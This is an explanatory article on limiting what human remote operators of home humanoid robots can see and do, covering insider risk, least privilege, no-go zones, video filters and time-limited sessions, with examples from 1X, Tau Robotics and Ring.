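# Access controls for remote operators of home robots: least privilege, just-in-time sessions and two-person authorization

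## Remote operators in home robots and the risk from insiders

Access controls for remote operators are the rules and technical locks that determine who may connect to a home robot remotely, what that person can see and move, and for how long. Companies began to sell and rent humanoid household robots in 2025 and 2026. People elsewhere watch through these robots' cameras and steer their arms and legs, for a few minutes or for a whole visit. Engineers call this teleoperation, and the remote person is the operator. The owner is the customer who holds the robot's account. Residents and visitors are the other people who live in the home or come to it, and they may never have agreed to let a stranger look in.

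### Why the robots still need people

Autonomous robots already deliver food in several cities and carry goods through warehouses, but Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* found no autonomous commercial deployment for most of the household tasks it assessed. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sends humanoids out to clean homes. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, said in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robot cannot climb stairs unaided and that mostly humans direct where it vacuums. By November 2026 his cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl was claiming that it could vacuum and mop without help, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), a summary of a magazine reporter's trial. The robot still needed a human pilot to make a bed or fold laundry. The pilot performed the motions, and sensors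 passed them to the robot to copy.

NEO, a humanoid from 1X, a US company with Norwegian roots, also depended on remote operators at its launch. Fortune (2025) reported on 30 October that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a *Wall Street Journal* trial. The Czech technology site SMARTmania describes an early press test in which, even under human control, the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. 1X has since shown a model meant to handle unfamiliar tasks without an operator, but it needs twelve seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement.

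Operators also rescue stuck robots, which can block a corridor, because doing so remotely is cheaper than sending a van. Tau's technicians step in when a robot gets stuck, monitor whether people keep their distance, and can put the robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor. Operators can only help if their own equipment works. On the magazine reporter's first visit, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat that had shut down the remote operator's equipment.

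A session also produces training data, because it pairs video of a real home with a record of what a competent person did there, which a robot needs to learn by imitation. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* quotes Tau's website, which describes the video as the training data itself, "not a byproduct of the cleaning." Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, said in an interview that Fortune (2025) cited on 31 October that the company cannot improve the product without customers' data. 1X lets owners refuse that use of their data and promises that the robot will work without it.

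Better software should reduce the first two needs. It does less to reduce the third, because a company that learns from sessions has a reason to hold them even when the robot might have managed alone. Limits on operators' access therefore conflict with a commercial interest as well as a practical one. Koch expects to phase out Tau's technicians around 2028 or 2029. Gatsby, a San Francisco rival, claims to have operated without technicians since May 2026, at $150 a visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*.

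### 1X's NEO

NEO is about 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and costs $20,000, or $499 a month on subscription. It is supposed to work alone by default. When they opened orders, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) explained in *NEO Home Robot* that the owner can book what 1X calls an Expert to guide the robot through a chore it does not know while it learns.

The Experts are 1X employees who work in the United States. According to SMARTmania, the owner schedules a time and, when it arrives, admits the Expert by voice or through the phone app. The Expert wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. Lighted rings where the robot's ears would be stay a different colour while the Expert is connected, which shows anyone in the room that a person is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and to keep the robot out of places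 the owner has closed to it. Owners can also operate their own robot from anywhere in the world with the app and a headset.

Most of this is 1X's description of its own product, and customers have had little chance to check it. On 30 April, 1X (2026) announced full production at its factory in Hayward, California. The robots were going to its research laboratory and to internal home testing, and the first customer shipments were planned for later in the year. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target for private buyers. SMARTmania adds that employees took the first robots home, that some American customers should receive theirs before the end of 2026, and that other countries will wait until 2027 at the earliest. None of the three sources reports a delivery to a paying customer.

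So the homes where NEO's operators have practised belong mostly to colleagues, who know whom to complain to. Customers' homes will be a harder test, and it may come quickly. 1X says that buyers reserved the whole first year's output, more than 10,000 robots, within five days, with a refundable deposit of $200. It plans to be able to build over 100,000 a year by the end of 2027.

### Tau Robotics in San Francisco

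Tau sells home visits by its robots, a service it began in San Francisco in late July 2026. In *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, Maxam (2026) reported in early December that customers could book one, two or three hours at a time, that two robots usually came, and that Tau had expanded to Los Angeles. The company still picks households from a waiting list. According to Menow's *Ces robots font le ménage chez de vrais clients*, a supervisor accompanies the robots when Tau drops them off.

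Each robot has one trained operator, who watches the live camera feed for the entire visit. PYMNTS, citing Tau's disclosure, describes the operators as background-checked employees who work on site at the company's San Francisco facility. The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) reports that, under the company's policy, the live feed reaches only operator stations in that building, although staff can open stored video from elsewhere. Accounts differ on how much the operator does. PYMNTS reports that the operator drives the robot while software handles balance and motor control. CBS News reports that technicians supervise the software and step in when it fails, while Maxam and Menow describe a person who hands a task to the machine and can take it back at will. These differences matter little for privacy because the operator sees the home throughout the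 visit in every account.

Tau, a cleaning service, requires an adult to stay in the home for the whole visit. It accepts no keys, lockboxes or door codes, and anyone present can stop the work at any point.

The service is still tiny. Koch told KTVU in August that Tau had eight humanoids, most of them used for development. After a promotional video of 29 October, the Italian site TecnoAndroid still reported eight, with about 160 hours of work over nearly 100 cleanings. Weinzierl gave a figure of "a couple hundred" cleanings, published on 6 November. The counts may differ because one is older. By either count, strangers have had at most a few hundred visits from the service.

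Reports of the price conflict too. Tau charged $30 for an hour with one robot at launch. About a month later, ekriti's *Ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ καθαρίζουν σπίτια με 26 ευρώ την ώρα*, a Greek news report, gave $30 for one robot and $60 for two. Newsroom America reported that by November the company was charging $60 for a weekly cleaning with two robots and $100 for a single visit. Maxam repeated the $30 figure in December, apparently from a July television report. Only TecnoAndroid reports that customers pay nothing and give their footage in return. The November prices are the best supported because they come from a reporter who booked the service as a customer, and the weekly rate matches the earlier price of $30 per robot.

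### What an operator can do that a camera watcher cannot

A remote operator can choose where to point a home robot's cameras, whereas someone watching a fixed home camera sees what the owner pointed it at. NEO's cameras sit at roughly adult eye height and go wherever the robot walks. Tau's robots also have cameras on both wrists, which an operator can point into a cupboard or behind a sofa.

A robot's hands add more to the insider risk than its ability to move around. Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in the CBS News report that the cameras could pick up receipts and bills. A fixed camera might capture the top bill in a pile, but an operator can use the robot to lift that bill and read the one underneath, open the drawer below the desk, or carry a set of keys to another room. Tau declines jobs that involve medication or cash, but the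 robot can still reach these items during other jobs.

An operator can also give residents instructions through the speaker on Tau's robots, but cannot hear their answers because the microphones are off. An operator may also be able to let people into the home. 1X lists opening the door for guests among NEO's functions from the first day, and an operator could use the same movement to admit anyone standing outside. Finally, a humanoid can hurt someone. Goldberg points out that these machines are heavy, may thrash about as they get up from a fall, and have grippers that can pinch.

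How much of this could go unnoticed depends on who is at home. Tau's rule requires an adult within earshot, who will probably notice a robot going through a desk but cannot see the operator's screen or a phone held up to photograph it. NEO's owner can admit an Expert through the app, and the published descriptions do not require the owner to be home at the time.

### Insiders

An insider is anyone with legitimate access through work for the company or its contractors. Operators are the obvious insiders, but supervisors, support staff, engineers and the outside firms that label video are insiders too. Insiders are difficult to guard against because they don't have to break in. An operator, for example, is connected to the robot because the owner asked for help.

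Insiders cause harm in four different ways, and the differences decide which controls work.

- A malicious insider misuses access on purpose and for private reasons: to watch a resident undress, say, or to follow a former partner.
- A careless insider means no harm but steers the robot into the wrong room, leaves a headset logged in during a break, or shows a funny clip to a friend.
- A bribed insider acts for someone outside who pays. A thief might want to know which homes stand empty in the afternoon and what is in them.
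- An impersonated insider does nothing wrong at all. An outsider has stolen a password or talked the help desk into resetting one, and the company's systems treat the intruder as the employee.

Tau's background checks mainly help screen out malicious operators, and only those whose past misconduct is on record. They do little to prevent carelessness and nothing to stop someone from using a stolen password. An operator may also be bribed years after passing the check.

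None of the accounts of NEO and Tau cited above describes an operator misusing a robot in a customer's home. This is weak reassurance because Tau has made a few hundred visits at most, NEO has barely been used outside its maker's own circle, and customers can't report misuse they never learn about, such as an operator lingering over a letter. For now, evidence about insiders has to come from robot vacuum cleaners, home cameras, and older institutions such as hospitals, where many employees can open records they don't need to see.

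The closest comparable case dates from 2020 and involved iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner. Development versions of the J7 model photographed testers' homes to supply training data, and temporary workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures. According to SMARTmania's retelling, some of the workers shared images in closed social-media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The testers had consented to the data collection. iRobot and the labelling contractor both called the sharing a breach of contract, which was presumably true, but the contract had not protected the woman in the picture.

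*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of how someone can steer a robot to record people in private, but nobody steered the vacuum cleaner into the bathroom to spy. It took pictures as its makers intended, and people with access to the files later misused them. The case is good evidence that contractors will share intimate images when they can and that a contract alone does not stop them. It provides little evidence of what people do with live control of arms and cameras. The paper also warns that teleoperation could let a malicious data collector poison the training data, so that an insider's conduct in one home would affect the behaviour of robots in others.

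### The vocabulary of access control

Four terms from computer security are used throughout this subject. A credential is whatever a person presents to prove their identity, such as a password, a hardware key or a fingerprint. Authentication is the check of that proof, for example to confirm that the person logging in is really operator 27. Authorization is the separate decision about what operator 27 may do, such as connect to one particular robot this afternoon and move it around the kitchen. An audit log records who accessed what, when and for what stated reason.

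A company can easily do authentication well and neglect authorization. It might require a password and a hardware key from every operator, then let each of them access any robot in the fleet. This makes it hard to impersonate an operator, but it doesn't protect against operators who are malicious, careless or bribed, because they log in with their own credentials.

Credentials can also be too broad. Sabouri's (2026) survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot, which has cryptographic keys unique to each device, with robots from the Chinese maker Unitree, whose fleet-wide credentials have shown weaknesses. If one credential works on every robot, a single leak exposes every home with one of those robots. Sabouri also describes a tunnelling service, disclosed in 2025, that kept Unitree robots continuously connected to the manufacturer's servers,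 possibly without their operators' knowledge. Such a connection could give the manufacturer's staff access that operators' login records would not show.

The finding is relevant to Tau because the company builds on Unitree's G1 humanoid. It does not apply directly, though, because Sabouri studied quadrupeds and Koch says that the cameras, networking and computers on Tau's robots are all the company's own. An outside test of Koch's claim would be useful.

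Controls also differ in whether they prevent, deter or detect misuse. Prevention makes misuse impossible, or at least impossible for one person acting alone. For example, software that stops a robot from opening a drawer protects the drawer's contents even from an operator who no longer cares about the job. Deterrence discourages people who could misuse the robot, usually by making discovery and punishment likely. Detection reveals misuse while it is happening or afterwards.

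One control may serve more than one of these purposes. NEO's coloured rings let a resident see that somebody is connected, and they may deter an operator who does not want to be noticed, but they do not show what the operator is looking at. An audit log helps detect misuse only if someone reads it, and it deters only people who know about it and expect it to be read. It does little to deter a careless operator, who is not weighing risks, or an impostor, whose actions will be logged under someone else's name.

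Børnich has argued that NEO is safer than a human cleaner because 1X monitors all its operators. The argument has some merit, since few people film their cleaner. But while monitoring deters and detects abuse, it prevents harm only if the monitor is watching at that moment and can cut the connection. The comparison also leaves out how many homes each person can reach, since a dishonest cleaner can harm only the handful of households that handed over a key, while an operator with broad authorization could look into a different home every few minutes.

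### An example fleet

Whether a control is worth having depends partly on how many people have access, how often they use it, and how long a household waits when a step is added. To make these quantities concrete, this section uses an invented company whose robots work alone most of the time and call for help when they fail, which is closer to 1X's plan than to Tau's service. Each call opens a ticket, the recorded request that gives the operator a reason to connect. The call leads to one session, the period in which one operator is connected to one robot.

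| Feature of the example fleet | Value |
|---|---|
| Homes, with one robot each | 1,000 |
| Help calls | One per home per day, spread over ten hours |
| Length of a call | Six minutes |
| Operators employed | 40 |
| Operators on duty at a time | 14 |

A thousand six-minute calls over ten hours come to 100 calls an hour, or 600 minutes of work, enough to keep ten operators constantly busy. With 14 on duty, the average operator is in a session 71 percent of the time, and the extra four cover periods when many robots get stuck at once. Keeping 14 operators on duty ten hours a day, seven days a week, takes 980 hours a week, or 24.5 for each of the 40 employees, which leaves time for training, leave and illness. Under Tau's pattern, which assigns one operator to each robot for a full hour, daily visits to the same thousand homes would require 100 operators on duty.

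The fleet handles 365,000 calls a year. If they fall evenly, each operator takes about 9,100 of them and enters any given home about nine times, often enough to learn a household's habits. If one call in 100,000 involved deliberate misuse, the company would have three or four cases a year. A supervisor who reviewed one call in a hundred at random could expect to find one about every 27 years.

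## Least privilege: limiting what an operator can see, move and open

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it as one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a paper about shared computers. They wrote that every user and program should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." They mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They also noted that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have less to examine if few people or programs hold it.

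Two of their other principles matter for robots. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless someone has granted it, so every room in a new customer's home would start closed to operators. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object. A robot built this way would check each command to walk or reach, as well as the operator's login.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists least privilege as control AC-6 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Organizations that apply AC-6 allow users, and software acting for them, only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks." Optional additions require organizations to review privileges regularly, log the use of powerful functions and keep ordinary users from running those functions. NIST wrote the catalogue for federal information systems, so a robot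 company that adopts it has to decide what counts as a privilege in a home, and should include access to cameras, arms, rooms and drawers.

Least privilege can keep an operator who only needs to see the kitchen out of the bedroom, and it can keep an intruder who steals the operator's password from getting any further than the operator could. It does not prevent misuse of the access that remains, so the operator can still photograph the kitchen.

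### What broad access led to at Ring

The best-documented failure of least privilege in home cameras happened at Ring, a maker of video doorbells and indoor cameras that Amazon bought in 2018. In a May 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine had once been able to open any customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. An engineer working on Ring's floodlight camera might have needed some outdoor footage, but could also watch recordings from inside customers' bedrooms.

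Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee viewed thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, some of them colleagues. He looked for cameras with names like "Master Bedroom" and "Master Bathroom", and often spent an hour or more a day watching. Ring's systems did not flag him, but a female colleague noticed and reported him to a supervisor. The supervisor at first replied that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts, and escalated the report only after noticing that the man was choosing videos of "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed part of his activity and fired him.

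Ring narrowed access to customers' videos in steps. From September 2017, customer-service agents needed a customer's consent to view them, but hundreds of other employees and contractors kept their access. Ring extended the consent rule to most of them only in February 2019. The FTC alleged that Ring could not determine how many other people had watched videos improperly, because it had not monitored who opened them.

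Ring settled, so these allegations never went to trial. The settlement order required it to pay $5.8 million, which the FTC used for refunds, and to delete certain older videos and the data and algorithms derived from them. Ring also had to set up a privacy and security programme that restricted human review of videos, require multi-factor authentication for employees and customers, and tell the FTC about unauthorized viewing of videos.

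The case is strong evidence for limiting access by role, because restricting engineers to the footage their product required would probably have blocked most of what the employee did. It also shows that harmless-looking data can help someone find intimate material. The employee searched by camera name, and a home robot's map may carry the same labels, so an operator who can browse maps of many homes could look for bedrooms just as easily. The role table below therefore restricts maps as well as video.

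### A role table for a robot fleet

The table applies least privilege to the invented fleet of 1,000 robots. A task operator guides the robot through a chore, and a rescue operator frees a robot that is stuck or has fallen. A data labeller marks objects in recorded pictures so software can learn to recognize them.

| Role | Live video | Microphone | Speaker | Driving | Arms | Home map | Address | Recordings |
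|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task operator | Filtered, during the session | Off | Yes | Rooms in the task | Objects in the task | Rooms in the task | No | No |
| Rescue operator | Filtered, during the session | Off | Yes | Slowly, to the nearest safe spot | Only to free or raise the robot | Immediate surroundings | No | No |
| Supervisor | Same picture as the operator, when asked to help | Off | No | Stop only | Stop only | Same as the operator | No | Sessions under complaint |
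| Engineer | Test robots only | Test robots only | Test robots only | Test robots only | Test robots only | Test homes only | No | Clips of a reported fault |
| Data labeller | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Blurred clips, view only |

Supervisors have less control over the robot than the operators they manage, because least privilege grants access according to a person's work, not their rank, and a supervisor's work is to advise an operator or stop a session that is going wrong. Engineers develop software on the company's own robots and see customers' homes only in clips of a fault they are trying to fix. None of the five roles needs a home address, which can stay with the staff who handle deliveries and repairs. Emergencies require exceptions to several of these entries, especially when someone has to send an ambulance.

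An operator's rights should depend on the ticket, not on their job title. The same person may unload a dishwasher in the morning and rescue a fallen robot in the afternoon, and should never hold the rights for both tasks at once. If the company gave each operator every right they might need during a week, most operators would have nearly all of them.

Tau already separates some of these roles. According to its website, as KTVU reports, supervisors and support staff can see footage when there is a complaint or an operating or safety problem. The company's engineers and the contractors that store and process its data also have access, apparently without that condition. The outside firm that labels Tau's video can only view it, according to The Gadgeteer. View-only access makes it harder to copy a file, but it cannot stop a labeller from photographing the screen. The pictures therefore need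 protection before they reach labellers, who were the source of the Roomba leak, but Tau leaves faces in its recordings unblurred.

### Unloading a dishwasher

Unloading a dishwasher is a good test of the table because it sounds harmless but involves opening things. Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek report that draws on Reuters, lists loading and unloading the dishwasher among the chores that Tau's robot does with an operator's help.

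Suppose the robot in one of the thousand homes can't grip a wet glass and calls for help. The ticket contains the task, the room and the reason for the call. The company's software uses these to create a scope, a list of the sensors, movements, rooms and data that the session may use.

- The operator sees through the head and wrist cameras, because gripping a glass requires a close view. The microphones stay off.
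- The speaker works, so that the operator can ask a child to step back from the open dishwasher door.
- The robot may walk within the kitchen, at reduced speed while it carries anything breakable.
- The arms may open the dishwasher, two cupboards and the cutlery drawer. The owner marked these during setup. The drawer with the bank statements is not on the list, so the robot will not pull its handle.
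- The map shows the kitchen and nothing else, and the operator cannot open recordings of earlier visits.

The robot accepts the connection only with this scope attached. As the operator guides the hand to the glass, the robot checks the target against the list before each movement. If the operator reaches for the wrong drawer, by mistake or on purpose, the robot stops the hand before it gets there and records the attempt in the audit log. When the last plate is put away, the operator closes the ticket, which ends the operator's access rights.

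A serving bowl may belong in a cupboard that nobody marked, so the operator leaves it on the worktop for the owner. That is a small failure, but a company that sees it every day will be tempted to add every cupboard to the standard scope. The regular review of privileges in AC-6 is meant to catch this kind of growth. For a robot fleet, the reviewer could check how often sessions used each permission and remove those that operators rarely needed.

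Even a tight scope leaves a lot exposed. During the six minutes in the dishwasher example, the operator still sees the medicines on the windowsill, the school timetable on the fridge and anyone who comes in for coffee.

### Where the limit takes effect

A limit on what an operator can do can be enforced by the robot or by the company's servers, or it can be only a rule that the operator has to remember. A privacy policy may use the same words for all three.

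When the robot enforces the limit, its own software blocks the forbidden command or removes part of the picture before any video leaves the home. This works against malicious or bribed operators and impostors using a stolen password, because an operator account does not let them rewrite the robot's software. It can still fail if the robot miscalculates its location. The company can also turn the limit off in an update, so it matters who can change a no-go zone.

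The company's servers sit between the operator's station and the robot. They are the natural place to control access to recordings and addresses, which the company already stores there. They protect live video less well, because the full picture has left the home before a server can filter it. Server limits on movement are also weak if the robot carries out every command from the server, since it will do the same for anyone who takes control of the server or finds a way around it. The tunnelling service that Sabouri described on Unitree robots is one route that a company's normal checks might not cover.

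Instructions rely on the operator to keep to the limit. They are inexpensive and can cover requests that software may not be able to interpret, such as leaving a half-finished jigsaw alone. A conscientious operator will usually follow them, but a careless one can forget them, and the other insiders have no reason to respect them.

An outside tester could find out in an afternoon which kind of limit a company uses. The tester would sit at an operator's station and try to drive a robot into a closed bedroom. If the robot enters, the limit is only an instruction. If it stops, the tester would send the same command directly to the robot, bypassing the company's servers. If the robot still stops, it is enforcing the limit itself.

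### Closed rooms, blurring and microphones at 1X and Tau

1X says operators cannot override its no-go zones. According to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025), owners can mark areas where the operator cannot send the robot. Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, reports a broader promise, that the robot will never enter these zones. SMARTmania points out a practical drawback of the broader version, which is that NEO can't clean a bathroom that is closed to it, even on its own. A better design would let owners close a room to operators while leaving it open to the robot's own software.

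Tau uses the opposite default. Its robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer includes those rooms when booking, and customers can also mark other rooms, areas or individual objects as off-limits. The website quoted by KTVU says that Tau tells the operator about these exclusions in advance and that the operator then keeps the robot away from them. It doesn't suggest that software would block the robot if the operator didn't.

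Each company's approach therefore has a strength the other lacks. Tau's default protects people who never look at the settings, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, while 1X relies on owners to think of restricting the bedroom. But 1X's promise sounds like a technical barrier, whereas Tau's depends on the operator. Tau's default will also matter less in practice than it seems to, because the chores Newsit lists include making beds, scrubbing bathtubs and cleaning toilets, and customers who want these done have to open their bedrooms and bathrooms.

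The companies also differ on blurring. Tau leaves faces unblurred in its training footage, although it promises not to run facial recognition on them. 1X says it can blur, but accounts differ on how much. According to Unpublished, the company can blur people so that the operator won't see them, while Oitzman mentions only faces. The difference matters when someone is undressed, because blurring only the face leaves the body visible. A blurred face may hide a person's identity from a stranger, but an operator who knows the household could still recognize its members.

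Tau's disabled microphones keep conversations out of both the live session and the recordings. This limit is simple and strong if the microphones are physically disconnected, but weaker if a software setting can turn them back on. It also means the operator can't hear a resident shout a warning. Software on the robot could recognize the word "stop" and halt the machine without passing on any sound, but this would require a working microphone. NEO needs a working microphone because its owner can give it spoken commands. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the Expert can also hear the room.

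Robotaxis offer an intermediate arrangement in which a sensor stays off until it is needed. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* describes the cabin camera and microphone as off by default. The camera comes on when a rider asks for support, when the car checks whether anyone is inside, or when an emergency requires an operator. A green indicator on the rear screen shows when it is on. However, the notice also allows Tesla to collect cabin camera analytics from early riders by default. A home robot needs its cameras to walk, but it could keep its microphone off, and send no video out of the home, until there is a similar need.

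Neither 1X nor Tau has published how it enforces its limits. 1X has not explained whether the robot or a server blocks a no-go zone, whether the zone also hides the room from the cameras, or what happens when the robot's map is wrong. It has not said how often blurring fails or made clear whether the stored video is blurred too. Tau has not described any technical barrier that stops operators from breaking its instructions, or any check that they follow them. Neither company has published an independent test of its limits. Until they do, it is safer for owners to treat these limits as promises and shut the doors to rooms they want kept private.

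### Seeing into rooms the robot cannot enter

A no-go zone marks an area of the floor plan that the robot may not enter, but its camera can still see into that area through an open door.

A robot can obey a no-go zone covering a bedroom and still see into the room from the hallway. If the robot is one metre from an open doorway 80 centimetres wide, and the bedroom's back wall is three metres beyond the doorway, a wide-angle camera sees a strip of that wall 3.2 metres across. In many bedrooms that is nearly the whole wall, and moving the robot slightly left or right brings more of the corners into view. Keeping the robot three metres from the doorway would halve the strip to 1.6 metres, but few hallways have the space.

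To stop the operator from seeing into the room as well, the robot has to treat it as a three-dimensional space and black out every part of the picture that shows something inside. The robot can calculate this from its map, its own position and the direction of its cameras. An error of five degrees in the robot's estimate of its direction shifts the edge of the blacked-out area by 35 centimetres at a distance of four metres, so the software should hide a generous margin around the door. It must also avoid hiding a toddler who runs out of the bedroom. The robot's collision software can keep using the full picture, while the operator sees a plain outline of anything that moves.

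Mirrors defeat a simple version of this method. If the software hides only the direction of the bedroom doorway, the operator can still see the bedroom reflected in a mirror on the hallway wall, which is in a permitted area. Depth measurements may help, because a reflected bed can appear to lie several metres behind a wall that the map shows as solid, and the software can hide anything that appears there. But depth sensors do not measure mirrors reliably, so it would be safer to let the owner mark mirrors during setup and have the software black out their whole surface. Windows at night and glossy oven doors cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

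A letter on the kitchen table is harder to protect, because the operator is allowed to be in the kitchen and look at the table, so limiting access by room can't help. SMARTmania makes a similar point about blurring, which hides a face but leaves the post on the table in view. What the operator can read depends on distance. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across 100 degrees, each pixel covers about 0.9 millimetres of paper at one metre, so printed letters two millimetres high are about two pixels tall and illegible. At 30 centimetres, they are about seven pixels tall and probably legible. A hospital's name in letters a centimetre high would be readable even from a metre away.

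Limiting what the arms can touch can protect the letter better than limiting which rooms the operator can access. If the scope lets the hands touch dishes but not paper, the operator cannot lift the letter to the head camera or pull it out of its envelope. The robot can also send less detailed images from the wrist cameras unless the hand is near an object needed for the task. Neither measure hides the hospital's logo, so it is safer for the owner to put the letter away before the session.

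A task that crosses two rooms can be divided into stages so that the operator has access to only one room at a time. Suppose clean glasses belong in a dining-room cabinet, and the hallway from the kitchen passes the bedroom. It would be easier to open the kitchen, hallway and dining room for the whole session, but a staged session keeps the scope narrower. The operator loads a tray in the kitchen, and the video turns off while the robot goes down the hallway by itself. The video resumes in the dining room, and the operator no longer has access to the kitchen. If the robot trips over a toy on the way, the operator gets a view of the hallway, but can make only the slow movements allowed by the rescue role. This approach works only if the robot can carry a tray down the hallway without help. If it needs steering the whole way, the task can't be done without a wider scope.

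A closed door solves most of these problems at once, and residents can see that it is closed. But NEO can open doors, so a closed door protects a room from its operators only if the scope also forbids the robot to open it. People seem to want controls of this kind. In *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people in the United States about social robots for the home and found that they expected tangible privacy controls and indicators that showed when a robot was collecting data. The robot in the study's scenarios could recognize faces and move around, but its listed features included no arms and no remote operator, so the interviews are evidence of what people want, not of what would stop an insider.

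### Filters on the operator's picture

The remaining approach is to show the operator less of the rooms the robot may enter. Daniel Butler, Justin Huang, Franziska Roesner and Maya Cakmak tested filters that do this in *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (2015). Every such filter removes visual detail to protect the people in the home, but the operator needs some of that detail to do the job.

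In two surveys about remotely operated robots in the home, respondents wanted protection from operators and preferred some visual filters to others for privacy reasons. The researchers then ran a user study in which participants operated a robot through different filters, to compare how well they could do a task with each one. They identified a filter that balanced privacy with usefulness for that task.

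This result is encouraging because it means an operator does not always need a clear picture. But one filter may not suit every chore. An operator can probably move a solid cup after seeing little more than its outline, but may need colour and fine detail to tell a clean glass from a dirty one. The surveys also measured which filters people preferred, not how much a determined operator could still learn. An operator who serves the same home repeatedly might recognize a resident by height and gait alone. A company that wants to use such filters would have to test them on each task, with some participants trying to do the chore and others trying to work out who lives there.

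Companies that sell filters for other cameras provide more recent evidence of how filters fail. A help page for EarthRovers, small robots that people drive remotely through parks and other public places, describes a feature that blurs faces in the front camera's live picture. The feature works best when faces are within about two metres, and the company calls it a work in progress. In the hallway example, a person on a bed three metres inside the bedroom would be four metres from the camera, twice the distance at which the feature works best.

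DroneDeploy's *Privacy Mode*, a guide to software that masks people in footage from site walks, warns that the software may miss people who are far away, partly hidden, behind glass, or so close to the camera that only the top of the head is visible. These conditions are common in a home, where people sit behind tables, stand in shower cabins and bend down next to a robot. These are the maker's warnings rather than measured error rates, but a maker has little reason to exaggerate its own product's faults.

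Even rare filter failures can expose someone. A six-minute call at 15 frames a second contains 5,400 frames. If a person is in view throughout and the filter misses them in one percent of frames, the operator sees 54 clear images of them and could capture any one by photographing the screen.

The choice of masking method also depends on whether the camera moves. Axis, a security camera maker, offers one method that masks everything that changes against a fixed background and another that detects human shapes or faces. It recommends the first for indoor scenes with strict privacy requirements and acknowledges that the second may be imperfect. A walking robot can hardly use the first, safer method, because the entire picture changes with every step. A robot standing still at the dishwasher could use it, but the mask would also cover the robot's moving hands and the glass they hold.

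Where the filter runs is as important as how well it recognizes people. Suprema's *Configure Privacy & Overlay Settings*, a manual for a video security system, describes face blurring that applies only to the displayed video, while automatic analysis runs on the original. This is reasonable for a robot if the analysis runs on the robot itself, which needs a clear image of people to avoid hitting them. It is a weakness if the robot sends the original to the company's servers, because engineers and labellers may be able to open what the operator could not see. To protect residents from operators, engineers and labellers alike, the robot has to filter the video before sending it and keep no clear copy that staff can download.

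Blurring faces also reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for permission over exclusion, because the filter shows everything except what it recognizes as private. Each mistake therefore exposes somebody. A robot could instead show only what the task needs. At the dishwasher, the operator would see the racks, the dishes, the marked cupboards, the floor and plain outlines of people, with the rest of the kitchen greyed out. If the software failed to recognize an object, the operator would most likely see too little and have to ask for more, which takes time but reveals nothing. The letter and the medicines would be hidden without anyone having to list them. Such a filter would be harder to build for tidying a cluttered living room, where almost any object may be part of the job. Before using it, the company would have to show that operators can work safely while seeing so little of the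 room.

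## Just-in-time access: sessions that exist only for a request

Just-in-time access is meant to keep operators from looking into a home when nobody has asked for help. The company creates an operator's access for one task and removes it automatically when the task or its time limit ends. Standing access, by contrast, exists whether or not there is work to do, so even an operator whose scope covers only the kitchen could look into it at three in the morning.

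Just-in-time access limits how long access lasts and ties it to a ticket, but a company can adopt either control without the other. With only the time limit, an operator can open a ten-minute session in any home without a reason, then open another. A company that only requires tickets makes operators have a reason to connect but lets them keep the permission afterwards, so someone who freed a jammed gripper on Monday could look in again on Thursday. A company that promises customers "temporary access" may be offering only the time limit.

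### A session from start to finish

When the robot from the earlier example still can't grip a wet glass after several attempts, its software sends a help request containing the room, the task, the type of failure and a random number that the robot has just generated. The company's server turns the request into a ticket and assigns it to an operator, rather than letting operators choose their own tickets. A separate authorization server checks that this person is on shift and logged in, then issues a credential for this session alone and signs it cryptographically so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

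| Field | Entry for this call | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Number 27 | A colleague taking over the session |
| Robot | Number 614 | Use of the credential in another home |
| Ticket | The call's number and the robot's random number | Connecting without a call, or reusing an old one |
| Scope | The kitchen and the objects in the task | Wandering into other rooms or drawers |
| Workstation | Station 9 | Use of a stolen credential from a laptop elsewhere |
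| Expiry | 14:12, ten minutes after issue | Coming back later |

The robot checks every field before it sends any video. It also authenticates the workstation and the operator's hardware key, so that a copied credential isn't enough to connect. The robot then signals that a person is connected, and the operator starts work. When the operator closes the ticket, or at 14:12 at the latest, the robot ends the session and permanently rejects that credential.

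The random number protects against an intruder who takes over the company's authorization server. The intruder could sign credentials, but a robot that had not called for help would have no matching number and would reject them. If the owner books a session in advance, the owner's phone can supply the number instead. This protection works only if the robot checks the number itself and the intruder cannot also install new software on it.

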